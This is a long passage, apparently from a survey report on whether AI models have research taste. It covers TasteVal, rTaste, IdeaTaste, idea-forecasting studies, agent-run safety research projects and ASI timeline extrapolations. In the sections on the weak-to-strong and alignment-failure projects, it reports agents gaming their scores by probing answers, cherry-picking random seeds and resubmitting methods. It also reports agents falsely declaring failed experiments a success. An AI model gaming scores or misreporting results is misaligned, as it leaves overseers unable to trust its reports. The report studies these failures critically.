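Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden data would be, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Building a good measure of progress is an important part of research, but the standard tasks provide the model with one.

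The tasks are also very small. Opus 5.5 proposed about two dozen experiments per run, more than a researcher who waits weeks for each result can learn from. TasteVal does not test whether models are good at deciding which small experiments will predict the results of large ones.

A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Models might do considerably better with the experts' budget, so the benchmark may understate what they can do. But their low cost matters less in frontier research, where the compute for an experiment can cost far more than the researcher. If an experiment needs $1 million of compute, replacing the expert saves about $9,000, while a multiplier of 2 saves $500,000.

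### Predicting the score

If researchers could predict the result of an experiment, they would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models make such predictions, using 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. They showed each model a new experiment's description, along with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores, and asked it to predict the new experiment's score.

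Dividing each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run makes tasks with different scales comparable. Always guessing that the score will stay the same gives an error of 0.61 on this measure. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because identical experiments give different scores. Models have closed about half the gap between these two errors, which puts their own error at roughly 0.4. If scores in a run have been moving by 0.10 at a time, the model's forecast is off by about 0.04 on average. A model could save compute by dropping an idea that it expects to do much worse, but it couldn't reliably choose between two ideas that might each add 0.02.

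The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. At that pace, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This is slow compared with a compute multiplier that doubles every three months, so better prediction probably explains little of the multiplier's recent rise. The models may have improved more at responding to results than at predicting them.

### Decisions in real research sessions

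Anthropic tested models on decisions from its own research. It looked through Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It showed various Claude models each session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher chose the better next step.

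Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) did so 64% of the time. Anthropic also tested the models at 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Neither figure is an overall win rate, because Anthropic chose the moments by how well the person had done. Suppose two equally good researchers, A and B, each make the right choice half the time, independently of each other, and a judge splits ties evenly. When A is wrong, B is right half the time and wins. The other half of the time both are wrong, and B wins half of those ties. B therefore wins 75% of the moments when A is wrong and, by the same reasoning, 25% of the moments when A is right, which averages to 50% over all moments.

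Combining the two results requires knowing how often researchers make mistakes. If 10% of their decisions were mistakes and the rest were strong, the model's win rates of 64% on mistakes and 20% on strong decisions would give about 24% overall. If half were mistakes, the total would be 42%. For the model to win half the time, about 68% of decisions would have to be mistakes. This calculation is only an illustration, because many decisions are neither clear mistakes nor strong choices, and Anthropic reports the 20% for its models in general, not for Mythos Preview alone.

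Another weakness is that the judge had access to the outcome of the person's choice but only a plan from the model, because nobody carried out the model's suggestion. That makes the model's plan look better when the person's step failed and riskier when it worked. Anthropic could get a fairer comparison by choosing moments at random and also asking for a next step from a second researcher who has seen no more than the model.

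The rise from 51% to 64% in five months, or about 17 more of the 129 moments, is more informative than either percentage because both models faced the same moments. These were real research problems without a ready-made score, so the result adds some support to TasteVal's finding that models are getting better at planning experiments. It is much weaker evidence about whether they have overtaken people.

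### What faster-improving taste does to forecasts

In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), how fast AI improves itself depends largely on research taste. The model forecasts three stages. First, AI takes over all the coding at a leading laboratory. Next, its research taste matches that of the best human researcher, and it can do all of the laboratory's research. Finally, it improves itself without human help, possibly as far as artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. Once AI does all the coding, the laboratory is short of experimental compute, and most further gains have to come from learning more from each experiment.

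In this model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the laboratory can run experiments. Suppose that rate stays fixed and taste grows in proportion to *A*^m, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Putting this into Jones's equation, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^m × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(m−β).

If *m* is greater than β, progress speeds up through better taste alone, which the model's developers call a "taste-only singularity". With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 7% faster if *m* is 0.6 and 7% slower if *m* is 0.4.

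The speed at which taste improves was one of many values in the model that its developers call "intuitive guesses". TasteVal offers a measurement. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the ECI since December 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, had been using about 8 points per doubling. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, so the new figure raises *m* from roughly 0.56 to 0.98.

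| | Kokotajlo's values | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of ASI | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of ASI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that each ECI point improves taste as much in frontier research as it does on small tasks with quick, clear scores, and that the trend since December 2025 continues. The 95% interval for the 4.6 points is 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's original value. Before December 2025, a doubling took 15.7 points, and that rate would have moved the forecast in the opposite direction, so the large shift depends on less than a year of data. Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues helped design the benchmark, which explains why its main measure fits their model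 so well.

The same trend affects whether AI research meets Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires each ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%. They leave research taste out of their estimates and defer it to later work. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experimental compute about 15% more productive (ln 2/4.6 = 0.151), almost exactly the amount required, but this gain applies only to the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn find that a laboratory where AI did all the work would pass the threshold if one more ECI point were also worth at least 21% more copies of the existing model. Cunningham and colleagues give a range of 15% to 30% for that value.

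If a third of spending still went to human researchers, the laboratory would pass only with values in the upper half of that range, and it would not pass at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI spent roughly a third on staff and two-thirds on compute, most of which goes to experiments. A laboratory that divided its budget this way would not pass even if its models' taste improved as quickly as TasteVal suggests.

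The forecast for ASI also depends on models getting better at choosing problems as quickly as they get better at experiments. TasteVal doesn't test this because it gives every model the problem. Its results also don't establish how well a model would plan a project from the beginning. *IdeaTaste*, which has agents propose research, finds that they are weakest at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach.

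## Can models tell good research ideas from bad ones in advance?

Outside a benchmark like TasteVal, a laboratory has to choose its own problems and approaches, usually before it has any results. Agents can write thousands of ideas, so a model that could identify the promising ones would make many experiments unnecessary.

### Ideas that scored well until someone tried them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), the first large comparison of models with human researchers, found that reviewers rated AI research ideas as more novel than human ones. In the study, 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) each wrote one idea for a new way of prompting language models, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their source, and 79 researchers scored them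 from 1 to 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but neither difference was significant.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the group ranked their submissions in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them in half and checked how often the two halves agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Reviewers of finished language-model papers at a leading machine-learning conference agreed 71.9% of the time by the same measure. The best model judge agreed with the human reviewers only 53.3% of the time.

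In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas to find out which worked. Each researcher received a randomly assigned idea within their preferred topics and could change details of the experiments but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from.

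| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects the final differences are not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is significant on all four measures. Some of the larger fall may be regression to the mean, because the 24 AI ideas had an overall score of 5.38 beforehand, compared with 4.83 for all 49 ideas that the agent had ranked highest. Even starting from 4.83, their score would have fallen more than twice as far as that of the human ideas.

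Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and some said so in their comments. Once they had the results, they could see whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six AI ideas called for studies with human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving those six out doesn't change the result.

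Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so those rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting than the others after execution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, so the study provides little evidence about what current models can propose. But it gives good reason to distrust any test of research taste that relies on experts' opinions of untested ideas.

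### Agents that rank their own experiments

*rTaste* avoids this problem by running every experiment that the agents propose. In October 2026 it gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven NLP papers released since August. Each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team of agents, and proposed five small experiments inspired by each paper. For each experiment, the model set a threshold that the result had to pass and estimated the probability of passing. It then ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Separate agents attempted all 415 experiments, with at most 45 minutes on one machine per attempt.

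Three models then audited the results. They and two other model judges, which searched for earlier work, rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. In a later review, 73 of these also counted as going beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would think of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of all the experiments that went beyond the paper in this way. Most of the other experiments checked one of the paper's claims or took a fairly predictable next step. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, both alone and as teams.

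The agents were less good at telling which of their experiments were best. The experiment an agent ranked first was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it beat the experiment the agent had written down first by only 3 percentage points (confidence interval −8 to 15), and the two were the same experiment 47% of the time. Writing an idea down first may itself reflect some judgement, but ranking the ideas afterwards seems to have added little.

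*rTaste* scores the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the experiment passes its threshold and 0.49 if it doesn't. The agents averaged 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by giving every experiment the pass rate from the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the original paper and the five descriptions, so the agents' own search through the literature and code had not measurably improved their forecasts.

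Using models as auditors makes these results less certain. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models tested. The auditors agreed moderately on an experiment's value but poorly on whether it had followed its plan. In one check, they caught 8 out of 10 deliberately damaged experiments. They may also prefer safe choices. They ranked sound experiments higher when the result passed its threshold, mostly because the evidence was then clearer, and they also favored obvious follow-ups. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence of a similar tendency in model-written paper reviews, which focus more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews do.

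*rTaste* has no human baseline, so 38% may be better or worse than a researcher would score on the same five experiments. The agents also knew that all five would be run, which gave them little reason to rank them carefully.

### Agents compared with a research community

*IdeaTaste*, from November 2026, scores agents' research proposals by comparing them with what researchers went on to do. Agents could search the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which *IdeaTaste* compared with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026. The first measure is how much the proposals and papers cite the same work. For the second, a model compares their ideas on five points, including the problem,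 the approach and the research plan, and gives more weight to the points on which papers rarely agree.

The agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match one another, which is itself low. On ideas, the papers' match averages about 12% because researchers in the same field seldom choose the same approach, so the agents' 18% of that level is a match of only about 2%.

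The human papers had an advantage because each had more than a thousand others to match, while the agents wrote proposals in groups of 300. To check the effect of this difference, *IdeaTaste* enlarged some groups up to 17-fold, until they had as many proposals as there were papers. The matches increased slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

Agents found the same problems as researchers much more often than the same solutions. For example, some models are divided into many parts called "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text. Loading experts from slower memory takes time, so in a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the part of the model that chooses experts to reuse those already loaded more often. One agent working on the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need next. Another agent proposed much the same approach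 as the paper, but such matches were rare.

To test whether the agents' proposals were worse or only different, eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 50 for expected success, compared with 71 for the papers. The gap was smaller for presentation (58 and 63) and for the overall rating (39 and 49).

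The review probably overstates the gap. Reviewers thought that AI had written the document in 86% of reviews of AI proposals and 39% of reviews of human papers, so any prejudice against AI could have affected the scores. Researchers also seldom publish ideas that fail, so the papers had already been selected for success, while the proposals had not. And in Si and colleagues' second study, reviewers' expectations of success predicted the results poorly. The six models were also not the strongest available. They included smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but no flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

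### Taste or conformity

Researchers spend months on an idea, so what they choose to work on is better evidence of what they think is worthwhile than a score on a review form. But their choices also depend on fashion, funding and what other researchers are doing. If an agent proposed something as important as the Transformer that nobody else had thought of, the proposal would match almost nothing in the next eight months of papers, and *IdeaTaste* would wrongly count it as a failure.

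The benchmark's own results suggest that, at least among the six models tested, matching more human ideas was not a sign of better proposals. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from the reviewers, with an overall score of 23. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few human ideas but got the highest overall score, 47, close to the human papers' 49.

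*IdeaTaste* concludes that proposals unlike any human paper are mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers gave them 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for proposals that matched a paper, but the overall ratings of the two groups were almost the same, at 38 and 39. The reviewers also belong to the communities whose choices define a match, so they may find familiar approaches more plausible. Agreement with a community therefore measures how well an agent predicts what a field will do, which is useful for anticipating competitors but doesn't show whether the work is worth doing.

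### Predicting which of two ideas will win

Models seem to do much better when they only have to choose between two finished ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from conference papers, removed the results and asked which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it look up earlier papers. It chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

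Wen and colleagues also had five NLP researchers vote on each of 45 harder pairs. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%), a difference of only seven pairs. Using only the best researcher on each topic would have raised the human score to 27, but identifying those researchers required knowing the answers. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, presumably less care than a laboratory would take before an expensive experiment. Even so, it is surprising that they did no better than chance on methods from their own fields.

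A system trained on published papers might learn to favour the newer method, because authors tend to publish methods that beat older ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea won. They also found that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system much.

A harder test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects in Si and colleagues' execution study. The system had to predict whether each new idea had beaten its baseline, and it was right in 21 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. If the new idea had lost in 21 of the 33 cases, always predicting a loss would also have scored 63.6%. No researchers made predictions for these projects, so the result can't show that the system judges new work better than people do.

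*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model. The researchers built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. After training on these pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single GPU, reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. They mainly compared the model with other models, not with people.

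The training and test ideas came from the same years, so this is not quite forecasting. The model could learn from one paper which methods were doing well and apply that to another paper published at the same time. When Mule and colleagues moved to newer leaderboards outside NLP, accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's. Their best model was right on 67.5% of Wen and colleagues' pairs. Accuracy was also lower when the two ideas' results were close (71%) than when they were further apart (about 85%), and a laboratory probably needs the most help with the close cases.

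Both studies use a scoring rule that makes the models look worse than they are. They present each pair twice, in opposite orders, and count the answer as wrong unless the model picks the correct idea both times. As Mule and colleagues point out, a model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, while a person who guesses once scores 50%. Wen and colleagues report that models without special training did no better than random guessing, with GPT-4.1 at about 52%, but they use 50% as the baseline. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer with the order on a quarter of the pairs, it would have been right on about 69% of the rest. Such a model might be fairly good at recognizing which ideas work but too easily swayed by the order in which they appear.

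### Why the results differ

The studies set different tasks and judge them in different ways, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

| Study | Task | What decides | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, proposals | Propose an idea | Experts, before any results | 5.64 for novelty | 4.84 for researchers |
| Si and colleagues, finished projects | Propose an idea | Experts, after execution | 3.41 overall | 3.97 for researchers |
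| *rTaste* | Rank five experiments of its own | Models, after execution | 38% pick the best | 20% at random, about 35% for the first written |
| *IdeaTaste* | Propose research in a field | Later papers | 18% of the human level on ideas | 100% by definition |
| Wen and colleagues | Choose between two given ideas | Benchmark results | 64.4% correct | 48.9% for researchers |
| Mule and colleagues | Choose between two given ideas | Benchmark results | 77.1% correct | 61.1% for GPT-5 |

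Choosing between two ideas is the easiest of these tasks to learn. Somebody has already thought of both ideas and decided how to measure them, and published papers supply thousands of past answers. No comparable collection exists of new research directions whose value is known. Training GPT-4.1 on the published answers raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Training it to explain its predictions did not help, so the system may predict what tends to work without being able to explain why. AI laboratories could improve on this because they also have records of failed experiments, which rarely appear in papers.

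Ranking its own ideas is harder for a model than ranking published methods, partly because its own ideas tend to be alike. The five experiments in *rTaste* came from one model reading one paper, and most were sound, so they may have differed little in value. Published methods come from different people and often vary widely in how well they work.

The tasks also reward different choices. Suppose idea A has a 90% chance of saving 1% of training compute, and idea B has a 10% chance of saving 20%. A will usually do better than B, so a good forecaster should pick A. But A saves 0.9% on average and B saves 2%, so a laboratory that can tolerate some failures should try B first. A laboratory that filtered its ideas with a system like Wen and colleagues' would tend to discard ideas like B. *rTaste* found signs of this tendency in models without special training. When these models judged experiments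 from their descriptions, their first choice was less likely than a random pick to be a non-obvious experiment that went beyond the paper.

A failed experiment can also be worth running. Reviewers in *rTaste* found that half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. Predicting an experiment's result is therefore a different skill from judging its value.

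For routine choices, a moderately accurate forecaster could still save a lot of compute. If a laboratory has 100 pairs of competing ideas and can test only one from each, it would pick the better idea about 50 times by choosing at random and about 77 times by using a system with 77% accuracy. The laboratory would need to test ideas from about 154 pairs to find 77 of the better ideas at random, so for this purpose using the system is like having about 1.5 times as much compute. At 64% accuracy, it is like having about 1.3 times as much. The gain would be smaller if the laboratory's researchers already choose better than chance, as they presumably do for the decisions they know best.

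Generating more ideas seems a poor way to make up for weak judgement. Si and colleagues' agent wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were left after the researchers removed near-duplicates. That was an old model, but the larger groups in *IdeaTaste* also showed diminishing returns, and current models still converged on the same experiment in *rTaste*. Human selection may help. When one of the researchers on Si and colleagues' first study picked the best of the agent's ideas by hand, the average overall score rose from 4.85 to 5.34, although reviewers scored the ideas before anyone had tested them.

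*rTaste* proposes a test closer to the decision laboratories face. An agent would divide a fixed budget among its own experiments and could change its plans after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget. Since some experiments would never run, the agent would have a reason to rank them carefully, and the human results would show how much judgement the task allows.

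## What happens when agents run a whole research project?

In 2026 several teams gave agents a research question, computing power and a few days, and left most of the remaining work to them. The agents did much better when the teams also gave them a score to improve.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a project on a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, so some of their corrections will be wrong. To imitate this, researchers have a small model (the teacher) label examples, then train a larger model (the student) on those labels, mistakes included. They want the student to do as well as if all the labels had been correct.

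The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the student's result after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 23% of the gap between teacher and ceiling, and one that brings it to 79.4% recovers 97%.

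In the main test, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. One of their simpler methods recovered 68% by training the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them.

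The human result is fairly easy to beat, because the researchers only tuned existing methods while the agents could try anything. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they also had only a seventh of the agents' time. But at $150 an hour, a plausible rate for a junior AI researcher, their 112 hours would have cost $16,800. The agents recovered four times as much of the gap for roughly the same money.

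People chose the problem, built the test sets and the score, and gave each agent a different broad starting direction. Without these directions, the nine agents soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and finished with a lower score. More detailed guidance made the results worse, whether it was fixed steps to follow or a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed when the agents tried them, much like the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' second study.

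The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which told them the correct answer. They also trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the one that scored best by chance. In a separate test on judging computer programs, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.

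Results on new problems are therefore better evidence than the 97%. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to maths and coding, changing only the methods' settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's figures quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). The coding result was still twice the human baseline. The second method worked in maths but failed in coding because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

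Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems. The method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test, though it wasn't the agents' best. On Sonnet 4, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The method needed the large model to show clear preferences between replies before training, and the preferences the researchers extracted were too weak. They suspect they extracted them badly. A single attempt can't establish how often such methods would transfer, but it shows that a method can score well on small models without clearly improving a large one.

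### Ten safety problems and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known problems with how models behave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The researchers chose three to five benchmarks for each problem. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked for up to 48 hours on ways to retrain a small model. Each method used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

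This score was harder to cheat. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know about one additional benchmark. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

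The results generalized better than those of the weak-to-strong project. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On each of the seven problems, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

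Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem. If they spread these evenly over 48 hours, they had made about 20 attempts by the time they moved ahead, while each human idea was tried only once. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A researcher who had seen this could have changed the training data and tried again.

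The team also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may no longer need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems. This finding is limited because all the agents read a survey of earlier human research before they started. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on published work. In the weak-to-strong project, by contrast, different starting directions helped a lot, though that team used an older model on a different problem.

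In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 avoided the problem of transfer by working directly on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent was trying to raise its score on this audit, which covers only the ten problems, so its model may differ more from the released version in ways the audit doesn't measure.

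### Papers graded by the people who asked the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that come without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first question was how the "personas" of a language model are structured and how to control them. The second was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data can detect that new data differ from the data it learned from. The researchers who submitted the papers wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at an approach, and later reviewed the results as conference submissions.

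Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to GPUs. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. People had to step in only to work around one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would instead get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

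Both authors rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got 2 and the other got 1.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the persona paper. He thought the agent seemed to have picked the five main personality traits by hand and had used a small training dataset, with little justification for what it covered. One measure might be circular, he thought, because the way the agent measured a trait could have produced the result. He also couldn't see why the method mattered, since it did no better than an alternative of equal capacity. The experiments looked to him as if they had been chosen after the fact, and he found the text hedged so heavily that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

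Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the second paper. The agent had tested whether several of the model's internal signals could warn of unfamiliar data. When none of them worked, it concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example", since a few failures can't rule out the signals that nobody has tried. He also thought the paper added almost nothing to earlier work and buried its findings in irrelevant engineering details.

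Both agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. Small tests often miss real effects. If an idea raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, a test on 50 examples will show no improvement about a quarter of the time. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never resumed its search.

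The agents also had their drafts reviewed by AI. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of running the better experiments they needed, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think reviewers like this could help train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewer can recognise a good one.

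GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the second question with OpenAI's own agent software, made similar mistakes. It did find real data that had changed in the relevant way, but it ran experiments too small to settle the question and contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

The design gave the agents some disadvantages. The reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged the weak negative result. The human authors had also spent much longer on their research. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study. Prejudice seems unlikely to explain the verdicts, though, because the AI reviewer found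 many of the same faults. The small sample is a more serious limitation, since two papers can't represent all open-ended AI research.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had already found some of these problems in older models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 for coding. Their agents produced ideas by combining pairs of published papers. The researchers chose four of the ideas after consulting the papers' authors, and three of the four projects failed. In one, the agent was supposed to combine a world model with a particular planning method. When training stopped after 1% of the steps, the agent replaced the design with a simpler standard method, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. The agents also ran a comparison even though the baseline was performing 95% below its established level, which made the comparison meaningless.

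The fourth project led to a paper on why one method of detecting jailbreaks fails. A conference for AI-written research accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 submissions. A person still had to notice that some of the output was degenerate, and people toned down the claims. Trehan and Chopra's agents often declared success when an experiment had plainly failed. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, saw agents give up attractive claims once the evidence went against them. Agents may therefore have become more honest about their results without becoming much better at designing experiments that could settle a question.

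### What a dollar buys

A laboratory choosing between agents and researchers also needs to know what each achieves for the same money. METR (2026) proposes comparing them by an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which agents and researchers would make the same progress on a problem. Agents are the better choice only when the budget is smaller than that.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Two of the leading contestants estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours of work and cut training time by 9.8% in total, which is about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a model estimate the effort behind other records, and settled on 16 hours for each 1%, or about $2,500 at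 $150 an hour.

METR then ran six models as agents, spending up to $10,000 on a run. The agents started from a training record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. At METR's rate, spending $10,000 on people would have made training 4% faster.

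The agents' costs included GPU time, which made up 70–90% of most runs, while the human figure includes only labour. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would make the agents cheaper without making their final result much better. The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human effort. If people needed $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400, which is more than METR spent on any run.

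The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes and thought about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept. These accounted for roughly 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step of training. One rejected change stopped training the first time a check reached the target, which is too fragile to rely on. Much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs", and less likely than typical human contributions to help with other models.

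### Low apples

Even if an agent makes better use of the first $1,000 than a person does, a laboratory can't get ten times the gain by running it ten times. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain this by comparing an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones.

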